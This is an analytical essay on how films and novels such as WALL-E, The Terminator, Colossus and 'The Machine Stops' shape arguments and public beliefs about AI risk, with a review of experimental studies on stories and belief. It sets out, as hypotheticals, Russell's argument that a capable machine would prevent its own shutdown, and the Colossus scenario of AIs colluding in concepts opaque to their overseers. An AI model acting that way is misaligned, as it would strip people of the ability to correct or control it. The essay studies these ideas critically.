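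Agar and Vilaça admit that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and this is the weak point in their argument. Without an estimate, nobody can say that people worry about it too much. People may have worried far too little before the films and may still worry slightly too little now. The paper allows for this in the case of climate change. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously, yet the film made a real problem more vivid. The pool of worry may also be less fixed than the argument needs, since Agar and Vilaça themselves point out that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying among them. Experiments can test whether stories about extinction draw concern away from present harms, and researchers have run some.

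Gradual disempowerment is closer to the mole-rat than to the tiger. It has no villain, and it would probably start with the loss of jobs, which Agar and Vilaça themselves list as a neglected subject. Their complaint about Skynet therefore doesn't count against the warning about gradual disempowerment, and may be a reason to give it more attention. *WALL-E* could even draw attention to the problem as *The Day After Tomorrow* did for climate change, though it too gets the details wrong.

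### What a literal reading of *WALL-E* leaves out

Heffernan's advice about reading applies well to *WALL-E*. Someone who takes the film literally sees a forecast in which robots do everything and people become helpless. As satire, it is about how much the society that made it buys and throws away. Meinel (2013), in *Space*, discusses the film in terms of consumerism and the American myth of the frontier, with Earth as the frontier to which people return.

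Read literally, the autopilot AUTO is an AI that won't give up control. Read as satire, it is Buy n Large's company policy, still in force centuries later, and it shows no ambition of its own. Someone who remembers the film only as a warning about AI has forgotten the company behind the machine, which is the displacement Heffernan complains about.

Dadgar at least includes the film's company in his account. He comes closer to the film's satire than the other writers who cite it, because he objects to firms that make money from convenience and vice.

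The film's hero is a robot, which is another problem for a literal reader. MediaCommons' *WALL-E and Utopia* finds hope in the closing credits, where robots and humans begin repairing the planet together. The film reverses the usual science fiction story of progress, in which humanity expands into space and finds paradise there. It would be odd to conclude from the credits that people must do without machines.

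Critics such as Tarr (2020) find the politics of *WALL-E* muddled, and the plot supports that reading. A corporation ruins the Earth, but nobody alive has to answer for it. The captain turns off one machine, and the problem of who governs seems to go away. Viewers never learn who owns the robots afterwards, or how the settlers will make decisions. The film is also a satire of mass consumption made by a studio Disney owns. A writer who says "as in *WALL-E*" could therefore mean any of several things, and readers may well think of a different one, so it would help to say which.

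### Where an idea came from

If Heffernan is right about the history, and everyone who fears AI got the fear from Butler or Kubrick, the novel and the film would have given them no good reason for it, but the fear could still be correct. If films alone had raised someone's estimate of a danger from 5% to 20%, the right correction would be to go back to 5% and then look for evidence, because lowering the estimate to zero would need a separate argument.

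Heffernan's article illustrates this well, although she uses the example for another purpose. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001* with Kubrick, grew up on science fiction magazines and a 1931 book about conquering space that mixed fact with invention. The studio promised that everything in the film could happen within three decades. The studio was wrong about a great deal, but people landed on the Moon the year after the film's release, and critics still praise its depiction of space travel. The film's spaceflight and HAL have much the same literary origins, so nobody could have used those origins to predict which of the two engineers would manage to build.

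The best reply to the charge that fear of AI is borrowed from fiction is to state the fear without the fiction. Russell did this in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, which will leave things out because they can't write down everything people care about. A machine much more capable than people will pursue that objective even at the expense of what the engineers omitted. It will also stop them from switching it off, since it can't reach its objective once it is off.

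None of this requires the machine to be conscious or angry. In a *New York Times* op-ed of the same month, which The Lowdown Blog reposted, Russell described a climate control system that is meant to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to have no people. He rejected "the science-fiction plot that preoccupies Hollywood", in which a humanoid robot wakes up and decides to hate humans.

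Heffernan would probably object that this still treats a machine as an agent. But Russell's argument requires no more agency than a chess program has when it picks moves that lead to a win, and he insists that machines have only the objectives people give them. Future systems may not have fixed objectives, and Russell himself wants engineers to build machines that are unsure what people want. That disagreement is about engineering, and *Erewhon* can't settle it. The case for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on a film either.

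### "Mere science fiction"

Some people go further than Heffernan and treat a claim's resemblance to films as enough to refute it. Russell's example is a report on AI in 2030 from AI100, a group that included serious AI researchers. The report said that, "unlike in the movies", superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably weren't possible. Russell complained that it gave no arguments or evidence for this.

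In a recent news agency report, IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance said that many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, with terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "And that's just not gonna happen", he said, without giving a reason. Ten days earlier, on American public radio, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues had presented films about killer AI as feeling more real than ever (*Cineplexity*, 2026). Both drew on the same stock of films, the broadcasters to raise worry about AI and Vance to reduce it.

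By Agar and Vilaça's definition, someone who worries less about a danger because it sounds like *The Terminator* has responded to an extrinsic cause, just like someone who worries more after watching the film, since neither has learned anything about the danger. Bostrom's advice to discount drama justifies some suspicion of predictions about an army of robots with guns, but it is no reason to doubt that a firm will cut its staff.

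Anyone who dismisses the whole film also dismisses any part of it that is right. Agar and Vilaça doubted that a language model could work out nuclear launch codes from web pages, which is a sensible objection to one part of the Skynet story. But in the same remarks in which he dismissed Skynet, Vance called the ability to help hackers the most obvious danger of the strongest models so far. That is new evidence about what AI can do to computer systems, and people should weigh it whether or not it reminds them of a film.

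In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), Hawking, Russell and two other scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was potentially "our worst mistake in history". They pointed out that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a brain does. However, they opened with a Johnny Depp film that was then in cinemas, which is unlikely to have helped their case. A physicist complained in an essay on the website Edge that many journalists seem unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot holding a gun, but scientists who introduce the subject through a film are partly to blame for that.

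Heffernan comes close to the same error when she writes about *A.I.* She treats David's failure to become human as a reminder that the industry can't turn its fictions into fact. But the Blue Fairy fails David because the screenplay was written that way. His failure is no better evidence of what engineers can build than HAL's success was. The film also shows advanced machines outliving humanity by thousands of years, and she doesn't treat that as a forecast.

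### Attention and responsibility

The science writer Philip Ball renewed the charge in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that society has let the industry set the terms of debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks the real counter-argument concerns this framing, not the probabilities.

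Framing may explain why Hubinger's figure led the news, but it can't show that the figure is too high. To show that, Ball would need to argue about probabilities. He came closer to doing so a month earlier in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), where he said that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. One could check that claim against a list of predictions.

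Coxon's case also counts against the idea that fear of AI excuses the companies building it. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He can consistently fear AI and blame the companies, because if the danger is real, the people building the machines are more responsible for it.

Heffernan's strongest points therefore don't depend on her history of the idea, or on her conclusion that the fear is irrational. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and someone has to answer for biased software even if a worse danger is coming. Journalists who ask every technologist about Skynet also have less time to ask about jobs, and the Skynet question would be a bad use of an interview even if Skynet were a serious possibility.

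Warnings about gradual disempowerment would also be clearer if they addressed her complaint about agency. "AI takes over the hospitals" leaves out the managers who replace the staff, the owners who gain from it and the officials who allow it. Naming them gives the public someone to question. This may not stop the process, because a manager who keeps the staff could lose out to a rival who replaces them, but it shows where a law or an agreement would have to apply.

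People who agree about who is responsible for AI can still disagree about how to regulate it. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports that Vance criticised AI developers for demanding global governance while continuing to build advanced systems. Two weeks later, when he dismissed Skynet, he again put the responsibility on the people who make AI tools, as Heffernan does. He concluded that governments should try competition and existing product liability law before creating a large new regulatory system.

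## The case for using stories in the argument

A writer can cite *WALL-E* without treating it as a prediction. Yudkowsky and Heffernan object to people who mistake invented events for facts. Their objection doesn't cover using a story to make a conclusion vivid, to find out what people value, or to come up with an idea worth checking. Writers rarely say which of these they are doing, so readers need some way to tell.

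### Four uses, with a test for each

Someone who uses a story as evidence thinks an event is more likely to happen because the story contains it. The story supports that claim if its author would have written something different had the claim been false. Some fiction meets this condition. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the dispute by philosophers and psychologists, gives the example of Hilary Mantel's novel *Bring Up the Bodies*. Readers have a fair reason to believe from the novel that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason, because historical novelists normally keep to the major events on record. They have much less reason to believe that she was as malign as Mantel makes her, because the record doesn't settle her character and Mantel claimed the right to speculate about it. A film set in 2805 has no historical record to follow.

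An illustration makes an argument easier to picture or remember. If removing a story doesn't remove a premise from the argument, the story is only an illustration, and its plot doesn't have to be plausible. Currie and colleagues think vivid reminders have some value of their own, since people are often tempted to ignore what they know.

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone works through to learn whether something is possible, or how people would judge it if it happened. These two questions need different tests. We can test a claim of possibility by checking each step of the imagined mechanism against how the real thing works. Currie and colleagues discuss *Fail Safe*, a 1964 film in which American bombers attack the Soviet Union by accident despite all the controls meant to prevent it. They report wide agreement that the film got the real procedures wrong, so its route to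 war fails this test, though it was specific enough to be tested. If the film had described the controls correctly, it would have given viewers some reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed, even though its events were invented. Anyone who wants to know how a plan could fail has to imagine the failure, because waiting for it to happen would be too late.

The way to test a judgement about an imagined situation is to change the details that shouldn't matter and see whether the judgement changes.

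A story can also suggest a hypothesis. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* collects stories for people who want to think about the future of AI. Its ratings combine realism, ease of reading and whether a piece evokes some specific useful intuition, and AI Impacts calls them very rough and probably inconsistent. Their roughness hardly matters if the story only has to prompt a question that nobody had asked. To test the hypothesis, someone has to name an observation, outside the story, that would count against it, and then check for that observation.

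### Sorting real citations

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 survey passes the deletion test, because its argument is complete without *WALL-E*. But right after mentioning the film, they write that humanity in such a state "is not flourishing", without arguing for it there. Readers picturing the Axiom's passengers will probably agree, partly because Pixar made those people look ridiculous. An illustration can therefore lead readers to accept a judgement that the writers never defend, and deleting it won't reveal this unless one also asks why the remaining sentences seem so obvious. Critch and Krueger used no film, but they did give a reason for thinking enfeeblement is bad, which is that it could lead people to mismanage dangerous technology.

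Grey and Segerie's argument also passes this test. Without the remark about the film, it still includes an account of how people might withdraw from one another into the company of AI systems, and of how automation inside organisations could turn individual weakness into a helpless society.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote their own story, labeled "Story: Autonomous Economy". In it, people let AI draft their emails, then give it more jobs with less supervision. Competition and the speed of business then push them to hand over still more, as in the survey's main argument. AI companions require no compromise, so people lose the habit of cooperating. Some people come to believe that AIs deserve rights, and switching them off is no longer an option. The story gives a cause for each step, so a reader can question each one separately. This makes it a much better thought experiment about what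 is possible than *WALL-E*, which shows none of the steps.

*The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) uses events in the film's plot as evidence. The ship's police robots fail to recognise WALL-E as an intruder, WALL-E fires another robot's laser gun, and emotions distract him from collecting rubbish. The paper concludes from such events that full autonomy for robots causes many problems. But WALL-E presumably got past the police because the plot required its hero to stay free. The paper does better on overreliance, where it cites a real study of how technology affects mental and physical growth, so its claim there doesn't depend on the film.

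The Daily Signal's *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* treats the novel behind the Colossus film as a forecast and asserts that many computer programs are already self-aware. Nothing in a 1966 novel could help establish such a surprising claim about computers.

Some writers use stories better than their own descriptions suggest. Graham, in *Work in the Future*, promises that real examples and science fiction together will "provide evidence and possibilities" about jobs, but mostly uses the stories to raise questions and then looks for answers elsewhere. After describing *TempBot*, a short film about a robot doing office work, Graham cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who says that chatbots could learn from nearly the whole internet but that robots have far less data to learn from. In another short film, *The Chef*, an ageing cook trains a robot that may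 replace him. Graham compares it with a South Korean restaurant where a machine now prepares the ramen. A worker there said that the machine had cut the workload, but also that people no longer felt proud of the cooking. One worker's account is very little evidence, but it describes a real workplace.

### What *Colossus* gets right

AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, posted a guide on LessWrong called *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*. The guide is about machines whose aims differ from what their makers wanted. It uses King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice to illustrate the danger of getting exactly what one asked for. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", a robot that must not harm people will hurt someone whether it tells the truth or hides it, and its rules don't settle which harm it should choose. AISafety.info asks readers to take these comparisons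 "as illustrations rather than arguments".

After a reader suggested *Colossus*, AISafety.info drafted a passage about it in the comments on its guide, *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* The guide's later text describes how two AIs in the film collude, exchanging ideas so quickly, and in concepts so opaque to humans, that their creators can't see the conspiracy forming. AISafety.info takes this to illustrate how hard it is to verify that an AI is acting as intended.

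That is a fair description of one danger, but it overstates how well the machines hide. In the film, the governments are alarmed enough to cut the link and restore it only because the machines have launched missiles. They know something is wrong, but they have already given away the means of stopping it. The idea about opaque communication is most useful as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by checking whether people can follow what real AI systems send one another.

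None of the stories in AISafety.info's guide shows people losing influence because institutions have stopped needing them. The guide comes closest with its remark that competition makes the rise of Skynet hard to avoid.

### Russell on "The Machine Stops"

Stuart Russell relied on fiction more openly in 2020, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. Wiblin doubted that people would stop learning once machines did all the work. He said that plenty of people learn things they don't need for their jobs, and that AI could make education extremely entertaining.

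Russell replied that people's curiosity depends on their situation. Children who survive alone in the wild, he said, don't write poetry, study physics or even speak. Scientific curiosity came out of thousands of years of culture, so the question is what kind of culture would keep it alive. He recommended Forster's 1909 story, about people who depend on a vast Machine, as "a pretty good exploration" of this. Nobody in it has a useful job, and the most useful thing they can think to do is listen to lectures remotely. Russell counted such a future as a disaster, along with nuclear war and the ruin of the climate.

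After the story, Russell gave his argument. He estimated that humans have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and said "it's all because you have to", since otherwise everything falls apart. Societies reward learning with grades, honours and Nobel prizes because they need people who know things. He thinks that once the need has gone, the whole system might decay very quickly unless people take steps to preserve it.

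| Step in the argument | What Russell offers for it | If one removes Forster |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could do nearly all the work that people do now | His view of where AI research is heading | No change |
| People learn mainly because they have to | The cost of learning, and the rewards that societies attach to it | No change |
| Without that need, learning will decay unless people act | An inference from the step above | No change |
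| A society without purpose is a disaster, even if machines look after everyone | "The Machine Stops", and his own reaction to it | The step loses its example |

Only the last step uses the story, and there it works as a thought experiment about how to judge a society. The prediction that learning will decay depends on whether people learn because they have to.

The trillion person-years don't show that. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so the estimate comes to about ten years of learning each:

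10^11 people × 10 years = 10^12 person-years.

This measures how much effort learning takes, and people might make that effort for several reasons. Wiblin's hobbyists are evidence against the claim that learning is "all" from necessity, but not against Russell's more careful statement that it mostly is. The children in the wild don't settle the question either, because they lacked parents, language and company as well as any practical reason to learn physics. A closer comparison would be people who already have no need to work, such as heirs and pensioners. Russell could answer that they live in a culture shaped by everyone else's need to work. That is true, and it makes his claim hard to test before it is too late.

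Wiblin tried again, suggesting that the machines might run everything well while people threw parties or did whatever fulfilled them most. Russell said that what fulfils people depends heavily on their culture. He mentioned Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which a society raises clones to supply organs and the clones accept this. He concluded that people are adaptable enough to come to accept even such a fate.

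Here Russell slips into using a story as evidence. The clones accept their fate because Ishiguro wrote them that way, and he could as easily have made them revolt. Russell also mentioned a painful ritual that he had heard the Incas practised. That example at least concerns real people, but the history of slavery and caste would be a far better source of evidence. The novel doesn't support his conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right.

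Earlier in the interview, Russell had discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where vastly superior machines called Minds run a civilisation and it isn't clear that the humans have any real power. He said that might be fine because people there can trust the machines completely. Forster's people also live under a machine that runs everything, so their lack of control can't by itself be why Russell calls their society a disaster. We can learn more about his values by comparing the two stories than from either alone. The comparison is limited, though, because Forster's machine breaks down while Banks's machines are reliable.

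Russell was more careful about endings. When he brought up *A for Andromeda*, in which people follow instructions from outer space, he pointed out that the characters realise the danger in time and that real people don't always do so.

### Can people learn from an invented case?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* gives the central puzzle as how anyone can learn about reality just by thinking. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has an answer that covers novels as well as science. In *Understanding*, Elgin (1993) argues that experiments and works of art both draw attention to features they themselves have. The Michelson–Morley experiment draws attention to the constant speed of light, and a Jackson Pollock painting draws attention to the thickness of paint. Elgin calls literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments".

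Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, explain the idea with Elgin's example of fabric swatches, which show customers the colours and patterns available. In the same way, "The Machine Stops" might be a sample of life without necessity. However, a shop cuts its swatches from the cloth it sells, and Forster had no such society to sample. His story can show readers what the idea of such a life involves, but not that the life would turn out as he described.

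In *Thought Experiments and Fictional Narratives*, David Davies observes that some philosophers distrust thought experiments because they are fictions, while others defend fictions because they are thought experiments. That defence helps only if thought experiments teach people something, which philosophers dispute. According to Borstner and Todorović, John Norton thinks they are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, while James Robert Brown thinks the best of them give direct insight into an abstract realm. Others hold that imagining a case makes people use knowledge they couldn't have put into words.

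If Norton is right, Russell could replace Forster's story with a few sentences and lose only some vividness. If imagining a case draws on unspoken knowledge, he would lose more, because a reader who follows Forster's characters through a day uses what they know about boredom and company. The second account seems more plausible for judging how a life would go.

Gregory Currie put the sceptical case in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). In *Book Symposium*, he doesn't deny that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs or new skills, but he thinks the comparison with thought experiments "breaks down under pressure" and that anyone who claims to learn from fiction should provide better evidence. Lamarque reports in a review of the book that Currie attributes this breakdown to the complexity of fictional narratives and the importance of style. Currie also suggests that readers may sometimes only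 be pretending to learn, as part of the same game in which they pretend the characters exist.

Two of Currie's worries apply to stories about comfortable dependence. The first is that novelists can tell readers exactly what a character feels. Readers can be certain that Vashti is content because Forster says she is, but they never have that certainty about real people. Currie also finds no evidence on how imagining an experience compares with having it. Viewers of *WALL-E* may decide that life in a hoverchair would feel empty or that it looks rather pleasant, but they have no way of checking either impression.

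Currie's critics accept some of this. Schellekens, in *Book Symposium*, calls the book a cautionary tale and doesn't find its case decisive. Lamarque is sympathetic but observes that Currie's definitions favour his conclusion before any experiment is considered. If belief has to fit the world and imagining only has to fit the story, a gap between them is guaranteed. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, complains that Currie underrates imagination in science, which advances through bold guesses that later discoveries may displace. That is a good defence of stories as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't justify accepting those hypotheses without testing them.

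### Music, faces and a verdict

Borstner and Todorović raise a harder objection, that the details in a story can distort readers' judgement. A good thought experiment leaves out irrelevant detail, just as a scientist looking for a cause keeps other influences out of the laboratory. Writers of fiction add such detail through emotional language, symbols and subplots. Irrelevant details can easily affect judgement even in short, bare cases. In the experiments that Borstner and Todorović cite, people's views on sacrificing someone for the greater good varied with the victim's ethnicity and nationality, and people judged behaviour more harshly when they could identify the victims. The order and wording of cases also affected judgements, including those of professional philosophers who knew the dilemmas. If changing a word or two can affect how people judge a short case, a whole story ought to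 affect their judgement more.

Films make the problem worse. Filmmakers use music to make an audience sad, close-ups to make it love a character, and the ending to pass judgment on the events before it. In *WALL-E*, the passengers' bodies can disgust viewers for reasons unrelated to who governs the ship. When the captain stands up, the film presents it as a triumph, and few viewers will ask whether he was unhappy before.

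Forster's story has distractions other than music, such as the solitary underground rooms and the deaths when the Machine fails. Russell calls the society a disaster because it has lost its purpose. Another reader might call it a disaster because everybody is lonely, or because so many people die, and would seem to agree with him.

The reply is to run the thought experiment separately from the story. Borstner and Todorović allow this, although they remain pessimistic about how much it can do for fiction. Suppose that machines do all the work and never break down. People live above ground in good health and see their friends every day. Nobody understands the machines or needs to learn anything. We can then ask whether this would still be a disaster.

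Many people who recoil from Forster's story would hesitate over this version. Anyone who still objects is objecting to the loss of knowledge and purpose, not to loneliness or death. Further changes can separate other concerns that the stories combine. If people understand the machines perfectly but have no say in what the machines do, someone who objects only to this version is worried about disempowerment. Someone who objects only to a version where people understand nothing but can still vote to change everything is worried about enfeeblement.

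The bare version has a weakness too, because it leaves out so much that readers have to invent the rest, and two people who disagree about it may have imagined quite different lives. A novelist at least gives everyone the same life to think about. Currie and colleagues add that moral arguments outside fiction also use plenty of rhetoric, and that a reader can put a novel down and think, which is hard to do while someone is speaking with authority. The second point defends Forster better than it defends Pixar, because a cinema audience can't stop the film.

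A writer who uses "The Machine Stops" or *WALL-E* to judge comfortable dependence should therefore give readers both the story and a stripped-down version of the case. Russell gave only the story, though he said enough about purpose for a listener to work out the stripped-down version. A writer who mentions *WALL-E* in half a sentence has no room for either, and should expect readers to rely on the judgment they took from the film.

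People who agree on all this can still disagree about how much stories change what their audiences believe, and whether calling a story an illustration makes any difference. They may expect control to pass to a single machine, as in *Colossus*, or to be lost gradually through many competing institutions. They may also disagree about whether people could regain control, and about whether losing it would be comfortable and, if so, whether it would still be bad.

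## What experiments show about stories and belief

Telling people that a story is invented does little to stop them from believing parts of it. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, mostly with short stories about ordinary life, and their results give some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that people remember films as if they were history. Experiments on AI are harder to apply to *WALL-E*, because several of the best ones used headlines or a public talk rather than fiction.

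### Absorbed readers

The usual explanation is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, measured it with fifteen questions, such as whether readers could picture themselves in the scene and whether their minds had wandered. Students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They then estimated how common such stabbings are and said whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised and whether people get what they deserve.

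Green and Brock ran this experiment with 97 students, then 69, then 274, and each time compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed readers gave answers closer to what the story implied. For answers about how often stabbings happen, the gap in the three experiments works out to a modest 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, roughly, the usual measure of how much answers vary from person to person. The more absorbed readers also seemed to dispute the story less. When Green and Brock asked the 69 students to circle anything in the story that seemed false, the more absorbed half circled about four things on average and the others more than ten.

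Everyone in these three experiments read the same story, so the experiments can't show how much it changed anyone's beliefs. Fearful people might also be more easily absorbed by a story about a murder. To check this, Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before the reading, and found that those beliefs didn't predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and beliefs that matched the story weakened too. This is better evidence that absorption causes some of the change in belief.

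Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made no reliable difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards, which is the most relevant result for anyone who cites a film. They told some readers that the account of the murder came from a newspaper and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. About a third of the readers in the first experiment later got the label wrong or couldn't remember it. Among those who did remember, the few differences between the groups went in both directions.

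Finding no difference between groups of this size doesn't prove that the label has no effect. Also, stabbings in shopping centres do happen, unlike events on a spaceship in 2805, so a reader who learns that the one in the story was invented hasn't learned much about the real risk.

### Facts picked up from fiction

A stricter test is to put a false statement about the real world into a story and see whether readers believe it afterwards. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three such experiments with short stories. Readers used both correct and incorrect information from the stories when they answered general knowledge questions soon afterwards.

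Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, added a comparison group and a delay. Of the 81 people they recruited in Cologne, 58 read a story about a kidnapping in which the characters mention sixteen supposed facts, eight true and eight false. One of the false ones was that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the sixteen claims the same day, and half rated them two weeks later.

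On a nine-point scale, readers who had read a false claim endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than the comparison group on the same day, and 0.61 points less after two weeks. The difference between ratings on true and false claims accounted for 7% of the otherwise unexplained variation at first and 28% later. True claims had no measurable effect, perhaps because most readers already believed them.

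Psychologists call a delayed increase like this a sleeper effect. It probably happens because people forget where they came across a claim sooner than they forget the claim itself. Appel and Richter cite Marsh and colleagues, who found that readers can usually tell which information came from a story just after reading it, but do worse a week later.

The evidence for the increase is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Endorsement of the truth after false claims fell by a further 0.27 points over the two weeks, and the standard errors in the paper imply an uncertainty of about

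√(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18

on that figure. The fall is therefore about one and a half times its standard error, which could easily be chance. Appel and Richter's significant result is about the gap between true and false claims. That gap widened by 0.42 points, and 0.15 of this came from higher ratings on the true claims. It's safer to conclude that the false beliefs lasted for two weeks than that they grew. Oschatz and Marker, in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, a meta-analysis that pools earlier experiments, note that researchers have often found stories more persuasive than other kinds of message, but they are describing effects immediately after people encounter the message.

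Neither warnings nor prior knowledge seem to do much to stop people from picking up errors from stories. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that the stories contained errors didn't make them rely on the stories any less. A third experiment reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that people took in errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence, and that they were as vulnerable on facts they knew as on facts they didn't. Calling a film "only an illustration" may therefore do little to limit its influence, at least if readers treat that disclaimer as they treat a warning.

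The analogy between these experiments and *WALL-E* is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. First, the false claims in the experiments are small remarks that characters make about the real world, which readers have little reason to examine. No character in *WALL-E* remarks that competition forces firms to replace their staff. Viewers might instead take their beliefs from the plot, and a general knowledge quiz doesn't test for that. Second, in work by David Rapp and colleagues, readers used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from everyday stories. Viewers may likewise find it easier to keep a science fiction film separate from what they know.

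### Three effects that people confuse

A film can change what people believe without making their beliefs less accurate. Readers of the kidnapping story might have ended up better informed if its characters had mentioned only obscure true facts. A film can also change which danger people think of first without changing any of their estimates. Critics who say that fiction distorts the debate about AI could mean that it changes beliefs, makes them less accurate, or changes which dangers come to mind first, and each claim needs its own evidence.

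The cleanest test of how an actual film affects beliefs about AI is *Meaning Through Fiction*, in which Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students one of two feature films. In *Robot and Frank*, a service robot looks after an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia. The comparison film was about a man who says he is building a time machine. Students who saw the robot film were about one point more certain, on a five-point scale, that they had a clear idea of what robots could do for old people. The difference was almost the same two weeks later.

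Their willingness to use such a robot hardly changed, with a difference of 0.16 points and a standard error of 0.25. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots suited their principles, and students who felt this tended to be more willing to use them. But they didn't vary those later steps, and they concede that a clearer idea might put some people off. With 56 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

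The study also didn't check whether the students' clearer idea was correct. They agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I could name several chores" that robots might do, but nobody asked them to name any. I suspect many people who have seen *WALL-E* similarly feel they know what dependence on machines would look like.

Hearing a film cited is a much weaker stimulus than watching one, and the experiment closest to testing a citation found very little effect. The American political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described it in Good Authority. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare people. Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, sometimes using the campaigners' phrase. Before giving their opinions, half the sample said which science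 fiction films and series they had seen from a list. The other half did so afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The causation between viewing and opposition could run either way, since people who worry about machines may choose to watch films about them. But Carpenter and Young assigned the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction among heavy viewers is some evidence that mentioning films can affect the views of people who know them best. Many readers of AI safety papers probably know these films well.

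### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

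The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second of these rises was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. If worry came from a fixed pool, as Agar and Vilaça's argument suggests, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

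One result suggested that catastrophic headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. In all conditions of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

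So the simple version of the complaint looks wrong, at least for a few minutes after reading. But someone can rate every danger on a list highly, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and an official has time for only so many meetings. Agar and Vilaça's complaint about journalists who keep asking about Skynet concerns these limits on space and time. Heffernan's claim about displacement is largely about people in the AI industry, whom Hoes and Gilardi didn't study as a group.

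Hearing the argument in person may also raise people's estimates of the danger, though the study that found this had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and answered objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. Of the fifteen who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

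Some of the audience may have felt that they ought to agree with the speaker. The survey also can't show whether their beliefs became more accurate. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, but the gap between their answers and the Harvard audience's doesn't show which group was right. Every experiment on AI forecasts has this problem, because researchers can't yet check an estimate of human disempowerment the way they can check an answer about exercise and the heart.

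Another difficulty is that the Harvard question combined two outcomes in one probability, that of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expected machines to kill everyone could have given the same answer as someone who expected people to live on comfortably with no say in anything.

### What comes to mind

Fiction was a common source of ideas about AI before chatbots were widespread. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of a list of AI films such as *The Terminator*. It also summarises a British survey by Stephen Cave and colleagues, in which most of eight common narratives about AI caused more concern than excitement. That survey recorded how people felt about the narratives, so it couldn't show that the narratives had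 made them more worried about AI.

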